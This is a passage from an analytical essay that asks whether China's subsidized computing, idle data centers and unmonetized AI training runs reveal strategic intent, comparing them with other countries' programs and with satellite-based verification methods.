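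A third official figure makes the first two harder to interpret. In September the industry ministry published a plan for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in all kinds of information infrastructure by 2030, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群* (2026). That is less than the NDRC's figure for computing alone, so the two must be counting different things.

The ministry also set a target of raising AI computing capacity from 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030, or about 44 percent a year (one EFLOPS is a quintillion operations per second). This target isn't especially aggressive. Capacity had already reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026, up 146 percent from a year earlier, according to United Daily News' *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026). At that pace, China would meet the 2030 target in early 2028. Chinese planners often set targets they expect to beat, but this one does not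 clearly suggest a crash program.

### What China has actually spent

The recorded spending looks quite different from the plans. According to CCTV, China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on its computing network in the first half of 2026, an increase of 6.5 billion. Computing investment at the other two state operators grew by more than 80 and 97 percent. Tencent's total capital expenditure in the second quarter was 52.8 billion yuan, more than three times what China Mobile spent on computing in six months.

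If the state spent 2 trillion yuan evenly over five years, it would spend 200 billion every half-year. China Mobile, one of the two operators that Bloomberg's sources expect to run most of the centers, was spending at 8 percent of that rate in early 2026. Either the state-led program had hardly begun or it will look different from the draft.

Other large figures represent money that has been promised but not necessarily spent. Inner Mongolia signed 13 computing projects worth 136 billion yuan in August. In September the Bank of China and its partners pledged at least 300 billion yuan of financing for the computing industry by 2030, including support for at least 100 important AI data centers, as Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026) reports. The national AI investment fund that China set up in 2025 is a firmer commitment but much smaller, at 60 billion yuan.

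The government's stated reason for the program is economic. Computing is one of "Six Networks", along with water, power grids, communications, urban pipes and logistics. Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026) presents all six as a way to raise demand and steady growth. Planners expect to invest about 5 trillion yuan in underground gas, water and heating pipes over the same five years. That is more than the 4 trillion yuan for computing, and anyone who reads the computing figure as a sign of a drive for power has to explain the difference.

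Chinese arguments for the network include security. Liu Yunjie, a network scientist, wrote in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* in October that a shortage of computing power would hold back the AI industry, smart manufacturing and even national defense. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* translates the passage and notes the journal's political weight. Liu is also chief scientist at a laboratory that works on such networks, and citing national security helps researchers get funding. His article is decent evidence that defense is one reason for the program, but not that it is the main one.

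### States that few people suspect

Many other governments subsidize compute, including several that hardly anyone accuses of seeking dominance through AI. The table lists the sums and aims that governments or state companies announced, except for China's, which come from Bloomberg's report. The sums are not strictly comparable, because some cover chip factories, training or research as well as data centers.

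| Program | Money announced | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| China, data center plan (reported 2026) | About 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years | Wider use of AI in health care, transport and city management |
| EU, AI gigafactories (2025) | A €20 billion fund, public and private | Let European companies and researchers train very large models at home |
| India, IndiaAI Mission (2024) | About 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years | Cheap compute for startups, researchers and public bodies |
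| Britain, public compute (2025) | Up to £2 billion by 2030 | Twenty times more AI compute for research |
| Japan, AI and chips (2024) | At least 10 trillion yen by fiscal 2030 | Rebuild the chip industry and secure supply |
| South Korea, AI budget (2026) | 10.1 trillion won in one year | Become one of the top three AI powers |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain (2025) | Total not announced; the sovereign wealth fund set up the company | Reduce dependence on oil |
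| United States, Genesis Mission (2025) | More than $320 million in early awards | Double the productivity of American research within a decade |

China's reported plan is by far the largest in dollars, but as a share of GDP it is in the same range as those of two American allies, Japan and South Korea. Spread over five years, 2 trillion yuan is about 0.3 percent of Chinese GDP a year. Japan's program is a little over 0.2 percent of its GDP a year, and South Korea's AI budget is nearly 0.4 percent. India's is far smaller. These figures exclude the separate funds through which China subsidizes chip factories.

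These governments also use most of the same instruments. India covers up to 40 percent of approved users' computing bills, and some have rented chips for less than a dollar an hour. Britain has promised cheaper electricity to data centers in designated zones, and said in 2025 that it would spend up to £100 million as the first customer for British AI chips. In the United States, dozens of states exempt data centers from sales tax, and the federal government has offered some of its own land for them. American support is easy to overlook because much of it comes as tax breaks.

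The Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission, and its laboratories include the three that design and maintain American nuclear weapons. The executive order calls the mission's central computing system the "American Science and Security Platform" and lists national security among its aims. An observer looking for a military purpose would therefore find the mission more suspicious than most of these programs, but those laboratories have mixed weapons work with open science for decades, and much of what the department has announced concerns energy, materials and biology.

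Fear of dependence explains much of the state subsidy for compute. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, describes governments seeking their own AI even when it costs more or works less well, because they think relying on foreign suppliers has become dangerous. This security motive leads to spending beyond what customers would pay for, but it is defensive. A state can want to keep its hospitals running if Washington or Beijing cuts off its access to foreign AI, without wanting power over either.

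A subsidy is weak evidence of strategic intent if states without that intent subsidize compute nearly as often as states with it. Suppose that 95 percent of states with strategic intent subsidize compute, and so do 90 percent of states without it. By Bayes' rule, learning that a state subsidizes compute would then raise the probability of strategic intent from 10 percent to 10.5 percent. Any further evidence has to come from the subsidy's terms.

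### A rule that favors domestic chips

The 80 percent target for Chinese technology is the most promising indicator of strategic intent among these terms, because it makes the program commercially worse. United Daily News' *陸官方力推算力網 市場訂單爆發* (2026) quotes Shi Tianhui, co-founder of a Chinese company that makes software for AI hardware, as saying that domestic machines are inefficient and hard to use, and that many customers struggle to run what they have bought. He has an interest in saying so, but an economist on one of the industry ministry's expert committees told a Chinese newspaper much the same about performance.

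Suppose Chinese chips cost 50 percent more for the same work and make up 80 percent of the chips in the $1 billion data center. The owner then needs $356 million a year from customers instead of $293 million. If the subsidy is strategic, the state pays the extra $63 million a year because it wants computing that no enemy can switch off, which would matter most in a war.

The $63 million may instead be an insurance premium against losing foreign supplies. If that loss would cost the owner one year's revenue, the premium is worth paying once the yearly chance of a cutoff passes about 22 percent. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022 and has tightened the rules several times, so a Chinese planner could think the chance is that high without having war in mind. The threshold may be higher, since chips already installed would keep running after a cutoff. But guaranteed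 orders also help Chinese chipmakers improve, a common aim of industrial policy.

South Korea has tried a similar rule. Its first tender for a national AI computing center, in 2025, required the operator to raise the share of Korean chips to 50 percent by 2030. Nobody bid in either of two rounds, and the government dropped the requirement. So a state can want domestic chips without having strategic intent. How much it will give up to get them may be a better indicator of intent, and South Korea was not willing to give up the computing center.

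China faced a comparable choice when Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell it the H200, a chip about one generation behind the best. Bloomberg reported in June that shipments had not started and took this as a sign of Beijing's growing confidence in its own hardware. A government that wanted only insurance might have bought the H200 while it could and also supported domestic chips. Refusing the H200 fits the strategic reading somewhat better, but it also fits a government that thinks its chipmakers won't catch up as long as customers can buy American chips.

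### Tolerance of losses

Losses are better evidence of intent when the owner knowingly keeps covering them, and a state can do so for decades. Lee notes that states can wait longer than private investors for returns on data centers, power grids and domestic chips, but cannot guarantee that customers will pay for AI.

Beijing has shown concern about losses. In October 2026 Xi Jinping warned against blind competition during a visit to a computing hub in Inner Mongolia. The next month *Study Times*, a Central Party School newspaper, complained that some localities had bought chips without properly assessing what customers needed. It warned that centers without business would struggle to recover their costs and could burden local state finances. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* reports both warnings, along with an NDRC call in July to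 match projects to demand.

The same commentary criticized some local centers for buying mid- and low-end chips that could not keep up with large AI models. This does not fit easily with a plan for military advantage, which would presumably start with the best chips available. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer gives a more mundane explanation: local governments raced to build data centers to meet official targets, often without regard to demand. She reads the new five-year plan as an attempt to regain control over where capacity goes.

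These are complaints about local projects, and the central government may well tolerate losses at the national hubs it cares about. Its policy is to build "moderately ahead" of need, which gives officials wide discretion over how far ahead to build. Whether Beijing closes or sells centers that keep losing money would be better evidence than reports in its newspapers. Chinese data centers already have vacant space, so this is already a practical question.

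### Who may use the capacity

If a government pays for compute and reserves it for the army or the security services, the purpose is fairly plain, but most subsidized compute is open to civilians. China's national computing marketplace has more than 10,000 registered companies, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Hubei province offers compute vouchers, and an official there said the vouchers go mainly to chip design, health care, technological innovation and animation, United Daily News reports.

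Civilian access suggests that the centers do not exist only for military work. But a registered company may use very little computing time, and neither report gives each type of customer's share. One large state user could use more time than thousands of animators combined. Some of the civilian categories are also ambiguous, because a chip designer's work may be for phones or missiles.

Governments can also change who gets to use compute first. China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency, and the US Defense Production Act lets the president put defense orders ahead of commercial ones. Both laws apply to compute whether or not the state subsidized it, so a contract that gave the armed forces priority access to a subsidized data center in peacetime would be stronger evidence of strategic intent than either law.

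## What do underused data centers reveal?

Whether idle data centers are comparable to surplus centrifuges depends on what "idle" means. The racks may be empty or hold chips that have no power. The chips may also be running well below capacity, or be too old or weak for anyone to want. A state could take over underused modern chips within hours, but empty racks would be useless in a crisis unless the state also had chips to put in them.

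### Measures of idleness

*中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), a commentary by 心智观察所 on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists five measures the industry uses: the share of racks that hold equipment, the share of equipment that is switched on, how hard the chips work, how much training they complete after delays and faults, and whether the capacity brings in paying orders.

Suppose a site has 1,000 racks, each able to do the same amount of work.

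| Condition | Racks | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants have leased the rack | 900 | 90% |
| The rack holds chips | 750 | 75% |
| The chips are switched on | 600 | 60% |
| Work done, in fully busy racks | 300 | 30% |

The owner can truthfully report that the site is 90 percent let, while a critic can just as truthfully report 30 percent utilization, and an analyst who counted only the chips that were switched on would get 50 percent. The gaps between these figures have different causes. Tenants may be waiting for chips to fill 150 of their racks and for a grid connection to power another 150, and the running chips may be half idle because customers use them mainly during the day.

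Chips fall short of their theoretical speed even when they are in constant use. Meta reported in 2024 that it got about 40 percent of the maximum while training its largest Llama 3 model, because chips spend time moving data and waiting for one another. The same figure could describe a well-run training cluster if it measures speed against the theoretical maximum, or a badly run site if it measures how much of the time chips are in use.

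People who quote these figures often mix them up. Guo (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, compares a Chinese utilization rate of 36.8 percent with a North American vacancy rate of 1 percent. These are different measures, so the comparison can't show how much worse China is doing. CGTN Japanese's *中国のAI向け計算能力が2185EFLOPSに到達* (2026) translates a Chinese figure for rack occupancy as an "operating rate", which would lead a Japanese reader to think the machines were busy.

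### China's occupancy and utilization

That occupancy figure was 71.4 percent at the end of June 2026. Xie Cun, an industry ministry official, announced it at a press conference in July, according to ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). Wang and Liu (2026), in *截至6月底我国智能算力规模同比增长177%*, apply it to all the country's computing facilities, so it combines AI centers with ordinary ones. Only seven provinces exceeded 75 percent in an analysis by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, according to United Daily News' *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026).

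Utilization figures are much lower, but most describe 2025 or earlier. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) cites CAICT's estimate that Chinese AI centers supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion. A card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. Guo's 36.8 percent comes from this estimate. A research institute of the server maker Inspur puts average utilization at about 30 percent.

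The CAICT estimate probably leaves out a large part of the country's capacity. A chip available all year supplies 8,760 card-hours, so 3.8 billion card-hours represents about 434,000 chips. If each were as fast as Nvidia's H100, they would total about 434 EFLOPS, but official growth figures imply that China had about 789 EFLOPS in mid-2025. Most chips in China are slower than an H100, so the real gap is larger. The chips it leaves out may be ones that big technology companies run for themselves, and those companies say they have none to spare.

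Reported utilization at individual sites is lower than the averages. *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, described an AI center more than 20 kilometers outside a western city where less than half the racks held equipment and the installed servers ran at under 30 percent of capacity. The site therefore used less than 15 percent of its planned capacity, and it cost over 30 million yuan a year to run. According to the same article, nearly 150 AI centers were operating in China by late 2024.

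JPMorgan has cited an estimate that up to 80 percent of Chinese data centers may be idle. 心智观察所 objects that the estimate lumps AI centers together with supercomputers and ordinary hosting sites. The older figures also leave out a lot of new hardware. Nearly 40 percent of China's AI capacity in September 2026 had been added since the end of 2025, based on the total in Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026).

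### Shortage at the same time

While local data centers look for customers, China's largest technology companies can't get enough good chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company's cloud servers had almost no idle cards. 赛格大道 estimates that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year on its best production lines, while demand for domestic AI chips exceeds 4.2 million.

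Some racks are empty because of the chip shortage. According to United Daily News' *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026), Goldman Sachs found in July 2026 that Chinese customers were moving into new data centers more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce. An observer who counted these racks as a hidden reserve would overestimate China's computing power, because the racks have no chips in them.

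Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad. According to 赛格大道, investment in data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor has reached $49 billion, about a third of it with Chinese backing. Companies have reasons to go abroad besides the shortage, such as serving foreign customers and using chips that American export rules keep out of China. Still, they would have less need to rent abroad if the idle centers at home suited their work.

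### The wrong halls, chips and places

Much of the empty space is in buildings that cannot support modern AI servers. An older hall may supply each rack with 5 or 10 kilowatts, while Nvidia's 72-chip racks draw about 120. The Korea Times reports that, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, these older halls are expensive to convert and help explain why vacancy is high despite a shortage. Such a building has little strategic value, even if its vacant racks raise the national total.

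Other centers have chips that few customers want. Guo writes that centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are running near full capacity, while most of those with lesser brands are idle. A large part of the problem is that developers have built their tools around CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so a company that moves a model to another brand can spend more on engineers' time than it saves on computing. Guo also reports that some high-end chips are worth 70 percent of their original price after five years, which would be odd if there were a general glut.

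Planners also expected demand for training large models, which can happen far from users, and local governments built centers for it in 2023 and 2024. Many companies have since decided to adapt and serve existing models instead. Serving often has to happen close to customers to limit delay, which Guo puts at up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai, against a target of 5. Western China has 32.6 percent of the country's AI capacity but only about 11 percent of demand, according to market estimates that Guo cites.

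According to Prime's *Китайский рынок вычислительных мощностей сталкивается со структурным дисбалансом* (2026), Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai computing company, identifies mismatches in chip type, timing and location. His account fits the evidence better than the claim that China has too much compute or the claim that it has too little.

### Eastern Data, Western Compute

National policy partly caused the mismatch in location. In February 2022 China launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a program to process data from the crowded east in the interior. About 80 percent of the country's compute was then in the east, while 70 percent of its renewable energy was in the west. The NDRC, China's economic planner, pointed out that electricity could make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. It also hoped that capital and skilled workers would follow the data to poorer provinces.

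In *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Irene and Nick argue that the policy rests on a misleading cost figure. Operating costs leave out the chips and the building, which make up most of the expense. They cite a colleague's estimate that electricity is only about 5 percent of the total three-year cost of a 400-megawatt site.

If electricity makes up 5 percent of total cost, halving its price cuts the total by 2.5 percent. A site that moved west for the discount would lose the whole benefit if its utilization fell from 60 percent to 58.5 percent, because the same chips would be doing less work. At 30 percent utilization, each unit of work would cost nearly twice as much as in the east.

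Electricity may make up a larger share of total cost at sites with Chinese chips. Goldman Sachs estimates that these chips deliver only 10 to 30 percent as much computing per watt as imported ones, so the same work takes about 3 to 10 times as much electricity. But they also cost two to four times as much for the same computing power, which limits how far electricity's share can rise.

Irene and Nick also find that the program moved less compute than its name suggests. Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, all in the east, lead CAICT's 2025 ranking of provinces by computing capacity. Only four of the eight official hubs (Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia) are really remote. Most growth has been on the outskirts of rich cities, where companies can find land and experienced staff.

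The policy has worked fairly well in Ulanqab, a western city in Inner Mongolia. The city has cheap wind and solar power and a cool climate, and it is close to Beijing. Its computing industry earned 5.68 billion yuan from January to August 2026, up 40.3 percent, according to CGTN's *From 'potato capital' to 'token city'* (2026). But the headline capacity of 12.5 gigawatts given by 赛格大道 includes planned centers, and only about 1.2 gigawatts were online in 2025.

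### What local officials gain

Local governments often judge a computing project by the money invested, the number of racks and the theoretical speed of the chips. A company renting the chips cares about the hourly price and whether its software will run. An official can therefore meet every target with a center that has no customers.

A data center is also useful to its owner as an asset. 心智观察所 explains that a state-backed local company can put it on its balance sheet, borrow against it, seek policy funding and show it to potential investors. The company gets these benefits when the center is built, before the losses arrive, and the officials responsible may have changed jobs by then.

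These incentives encourage cities to copy one another. 赛格大道 cites a count in which 119 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities mention AI in their current five-year plans. In 2024, public bodies issued 458 tenders connected with AI computing centers. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a 1.5 billion yuan center.

If local ambition explains the surplus, idle capacity should be concentrated in small centers owned by local governments. If the central government were building a reserve, the idle capacity would more likely be in large, modern sites under central control. Guo's figures mostly support the local explanation. Centers with about 1,000 chips run at 25 to 45 percent utilization if they are in the west or state-owned, while the best centers of that size reach 60 to 85 percent. The three national telecom operators make money on computing overall, and local state platforms account for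 much of the idle capacity.

Guo reports, however, that clusters of more than 10,000 chips have over 70 percent of their racks filled, but their servers run at only 25 to 40 percent. These sites would be the most useful to a military planner. They may also just be new, since a large cluster takes time to fill, and Guo notes that the first two or three years carry a high risk of losses.

### The strategic reading and Beijing's conduct

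The TOP500 list of supercomputers is a poor basis for judging whether China has a hidden reserve of computing power. In April 2026 China announced 1,882 EFLOPS of AI capacity, more than 6,000 times what its entries in the list would suggest. Some experts speculated about a "dark pool", according to Chen in *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helps compile the list, explained that China had stopped submitting its best machines and that figures for AI computing are normally higher than those for general computing.

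Beijing has been trying to reduce idle capacity since at least 2025. That July, Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing and electric vehicles, according to United Daily News' *習近平罕見批評地方 爭相發展AI與新能源汽車*. In August, officials described a national platform that would let eastern companies use idle machines in the west. People's Daily's *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (2025) describes a Beijing health care company that ran a job in Ningxia for 10,000 yuan instead of spending over 2 million on servers. By January 2026, the authorities had begun selling surplus capacity, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026).

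The NDRC's July call to match projects to demand and Xi's October warning against blind competition are part of the same campaign, but Xi did not ask officials to stop building. During his October visit to Ulanqab, he said the industry had broad prospects. He asked for existing centers to run efficiently and for later ones to be finished on schedule, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *习近平考察中国AI算力重镇乌兰察布*.

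The *Study Times* commentary that followed in November was harsher. According to etnet's *學習時報：算力供給要避免「一哄而上」* (2026), it accused localities of grabbing land and resources as an "admission ticket" to the industry. It also said that the market should play the decisive role in allocating resources and predicted that the industry would keep growing. A party newspaper's criticism of local officials doesn't necessarily reflect everything the central government is doing, but this commentary repeated complaints that Xi and the NDRC had already made.

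A government hiding a reserve in these centers would be unlikely to draw attention to them, fill them with tenants and tell localities to stop adding to them, but it might do some of this if it wanted the reserve to be usable. Scattered centers with incompatible chips would be of little help in an emergency, so connecting them would serve military as well as commercial purposes. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026) reports that in May Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang asked for dispersed resources to be integrated and called computing power an indicator of a nation's comprehensive strength.

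Liu Yunjie's *Qiushi* article, translated by Ginger River Review, proposes using fast links to turn scattered data centers into one immense supercomputer. It cites tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart was 98 percent as efficient as training at one site. Most of China's capacity is not yet available this way. At the end of 2025, the state's trial platform could schedule only about 7 percent of it, according to figures in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

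American export controls give Beijing a commercial reason to put idle capacity to use. Kendra Schaefer argues in DigiChina's forum that China is trying to get more work out of the hardware it has because it can't easily get better chips. The campaign against idle capacity is therefore fairly weak evidence against a hidden reserve. Suppose that 80 percent of governments with no plan for a hidden reserve would run a campaign like this, and 40 percent of governments with such a plan would. Someone who had put the chance of a plan at 10 percent would lower it to about 5 percent after seeing the campaign.

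### What a deliberate reserve would look like

A government that was saving computing power for a crisis would want current chips, unlike those in the local centers that *Study Times* criticized. Chips also become outdated while idle, whereas uranium can be stored for decades without losing its value for a weapon. If a chip has a useful life of five years, a year in reserve uses up a fifth of it, so the owner would have to keep replacing unused hardware.

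A reserve for training large models would need fast links between its chips. 心智观察所 writes that 1,000 poorly connected chips may accomplish less than 200 in a well-tuned cluster. The reserve would therefore be concentrated in a few big sites, unless long-distance links work as well in practice as Liu hopes. It would also need a secure power supply, with enough generation or grid capacity to run every chip at once. Commercial data centers want reliable power too, so a secure supply is weak evidence of such a reserve by itself.

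The clearest sign of a reserve would be that the owner made no effort to find tenants. Good chips are so scarce in China that an owner could rent them out almost immediately. If a large site had modern chips, fast links and a working power connection but stayed idle for a year, the owner would be turning down a lot of money. That would be much better evidence of a reserve than the empty racks in remote towns.

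China has announced one site with some of these features. The first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips began operating in Zhengzhou in 2026. HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* reports that the cluster supports more than 300 kinds of computing task in 26 fields, including new materials and drugs. It evidently has users, but the report doesn't give its utilization or each user's share of computing time.

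### What outsiders can see

Satellites can help an observer check whether a data center exists and how large it is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests this with ordinary optical images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee. Analysts can use such images to identify the main halls, electrical substations, gas turbines, backup generators and some cooling equipment.

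Relying on developers' announcements can lead an observer to count data center capacity that does not exist. In October 2024, the developer Khazna announced a 100-megawatt center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Khazna reported in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations. What appear to be the steel supports were only nearing completion in August, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

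The Memphis site belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and houses its Colossus supercomputer. The local utility had published the power ratings of two substations there, and the study used them to estimate that a third, of similar size, could supply about 150 megawatts. The utility later broadly confirmed this estimate. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when xAI had permission for 15. Researchers at Epoch AI counted the site's cooling equipment and estimated its total power at between 200 and 500 megawatts. The published capacity was 300 megawatts.

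That range is too wide to show whether a site is half idle. Cooling equipment also indicates only how much heat a building could remove, because analysts can count the fans but can't see how fast they turn. Optical images don't show the number or type of chips, the links between them or the work they are doing. Once construction ends, little changes outside except the cars in the parking lot.

Images taken during construction are more useful because they may show where the rows of racks will go before the roof hides the layout. An analyst could also divide a hall's estimated power by its floor area to judge whether it can hold modern AI servers. This would help separate old low-density buildings from sites that might matter strategically. Small centers in ordinary buildings are much harder to study, and analysts usually need to know a site's location before they start.

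Thermal images could come closer to measuring use, since nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat. In March 2026, the imaging company SatVu launched a satellite that can distinguish features as small as 3.5 meters by their heat. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using such images to study data centers but has not tested the idea. Repeated images might distinguish a busy hall from an empty one, but they would not show who was using the chips or whether the owner of a cold hall was looking for tenants.

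## What do training runs with no revenue path reveal?

A data center can run at full capacity and earn nothing if its chips are training a model that nobody will pay to use. Unlike Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium, which no Iranian reactor could use, an unsold model can still make money for its developer.

### How a training run is meant to pay

The simplest way for a developer to earn money from a model is to sell access to it. A company can also build the model into products that already make money, as Google does with search and advertising.

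Developers sometimes distill one of their large models into a smaller one that costs less to serve. In April 2025 Meta announced a very large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, and said it had used Behemoth to teach a smaller model that it was releasing. Meta then postponed Behemoth's release, so an outsider would have found no revenue from it.

Suppose a training run costs $300 million and the company spends $2 billion a year serving customers. If a model distilled from that run does the same work with 20 percent less computing, the company saves $400 million a year, and the run pays for itself in nine months. The accounts would show lower serving costs but no income from the large model. Developers rarely say which of their cheaper models they distilled. OpenAI, for example, advertises GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of the price, but distillation is only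 one way to make such a model.

Developers also have strong models write practice problems, attempt them and grade the attempts, and then train the next model on the results. A model can also help the company's researchers write code and run experiments. This last use is the hardest for outsiders to value and matters most for judging strategic intent.

### Most research computing never becomes a product

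OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and only about a tenth paid for the final training runs of released models. Serving customers cost another $1.8 billion. These totals come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

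*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong.

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
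| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, tests of new ideas, and models that the companies never released. The shares are rough. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. The shares also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the split in computing operations would be different.

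No comparable breakdown seems to exist for 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. At the 2024 proportions, about $33 billion of that would go to research other than final runs, but the proportions have probably changed, because OpenAI's sales have grown about tenfold since 2024 and serving customers must take a larger share.

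Even so, the older figures show that an observer can learn little from computing that produces no product. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing went to something other than the final training of released models. If all of a secret military project's computing would also fit that description, observing such computing gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, which would raise a 10 percent suspicion to 11 percent.

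A military project could also be hidden in this spending. A secret run that cost as much as all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 would have used about a tenth of OpenAI's research budget. An observer would have stronger evidence if a single run occupied a large cluster for months and no model followed, because most experiments are much smaller. But companies and public institutions have trained large models that earned little or nothing, and many explained why.

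### Who pays for models that earn little

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap models surprised the industry in early 2025, had no outside investors for about three years. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* says its funding in that period came entirely from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, also founded. *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) describes the money as Liang's personal wealth.

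Either source could have covered DeepSeek's costs. High-Flyer manages about $10 billion and returned 56.6 percent in 2025, according to Catenaa. If it charged a common hedge fund fee of 20 percent of gains, that return on just half its money would bring in more than $500 million. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

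The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that Liang told investors he puts basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profit and plans to keep releasing models openly. In a 2024 interview, he said that China should contribute to innovation instead of following others. That motive is partly national, but it is closer to prestige than to military power.

DeepSeek's funding changed in June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports the round and a later filing that valued the company at more than 350 billion yuan. Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan himself. Catenaa reports that China's state AI fund is the only investor with direct equity and a vote. In July DeepSeek told prospective backers of a second round that it was pausing fundraising, according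 to Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026). Sacra cites an unconfirmed Crunchbase report that DeepSeek raised another $15.9 billion in October.

The state fund therefore bought its stake after DeepSeek had shown that its models were valuable. An observer looking for training without a commercial sponsor would have been most suspicious of DeepSeek before 2026, while a hedge fund was paying for its training. In 2025, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military, and pointed to Chinese procurement records that mentioned the company. Those records are better evidence of military use than DeepSeek's losses are.

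Other companies have given away models for commercial reasons. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which would have cost roughly $60 million at $2 per chip-hour, and let most people use it for free. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta's business didn't depend on selling access to models and that he didn't want Meta to rely on a rival's closed system. Advertising revenue paid for the training, and Meta expected to benefit if outside developers improved the tools it used.

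Governments and universities also train models without expecting sales. In 2022 more than 1,000 researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, produced the language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. French research agencies contributed computing time worth about €3 million so that researchers could study a large multilingual model in the open. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing center released Apertus, a publicly funded model, in 2025 for similar reasons. In the United States, Argonne National Laboratory has been developing AuroraGPT, a family of models for scientists, on a supercomputer that the Department of Energy paid for.

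Some public projects also have commercial sponsors. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised a combined $152 million for open scientific models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Nvidia has a commercial interest in researchers building their work around its chips.

BLOOM's computing grant was tiny compared with what commercial developers spend, so a state that spent $1 billion on one model and earned nothing from it would stand out more. But a weapons program may not need to train its own model. In 2025 Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, installed an OpenAI model on one of its supercomputers for national security research. Paying customers were already covering part of that model's cost, so an observer looking for training with no revenue would have noticed Argonne's science models but missed this one.

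### Strong models that companies held back

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model that customers could not use. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. In September OpenAI had also claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That effort used a large number of AI agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing.

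The claims still need checking. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42 percent of the main results had versions that a computer could verify.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI turned to harder problems because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics tests. The company also said it was working to release the model, but gave no date. An outsider who saw the computing bill and no product might reasonably have suspected a secret purpose rather than this ordinary one, especially since advanced mathematics is useful in code-breaking. The results were also good publicity, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its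 unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel had urged AI companies not to turn such breakthroughs into marketing exercises.

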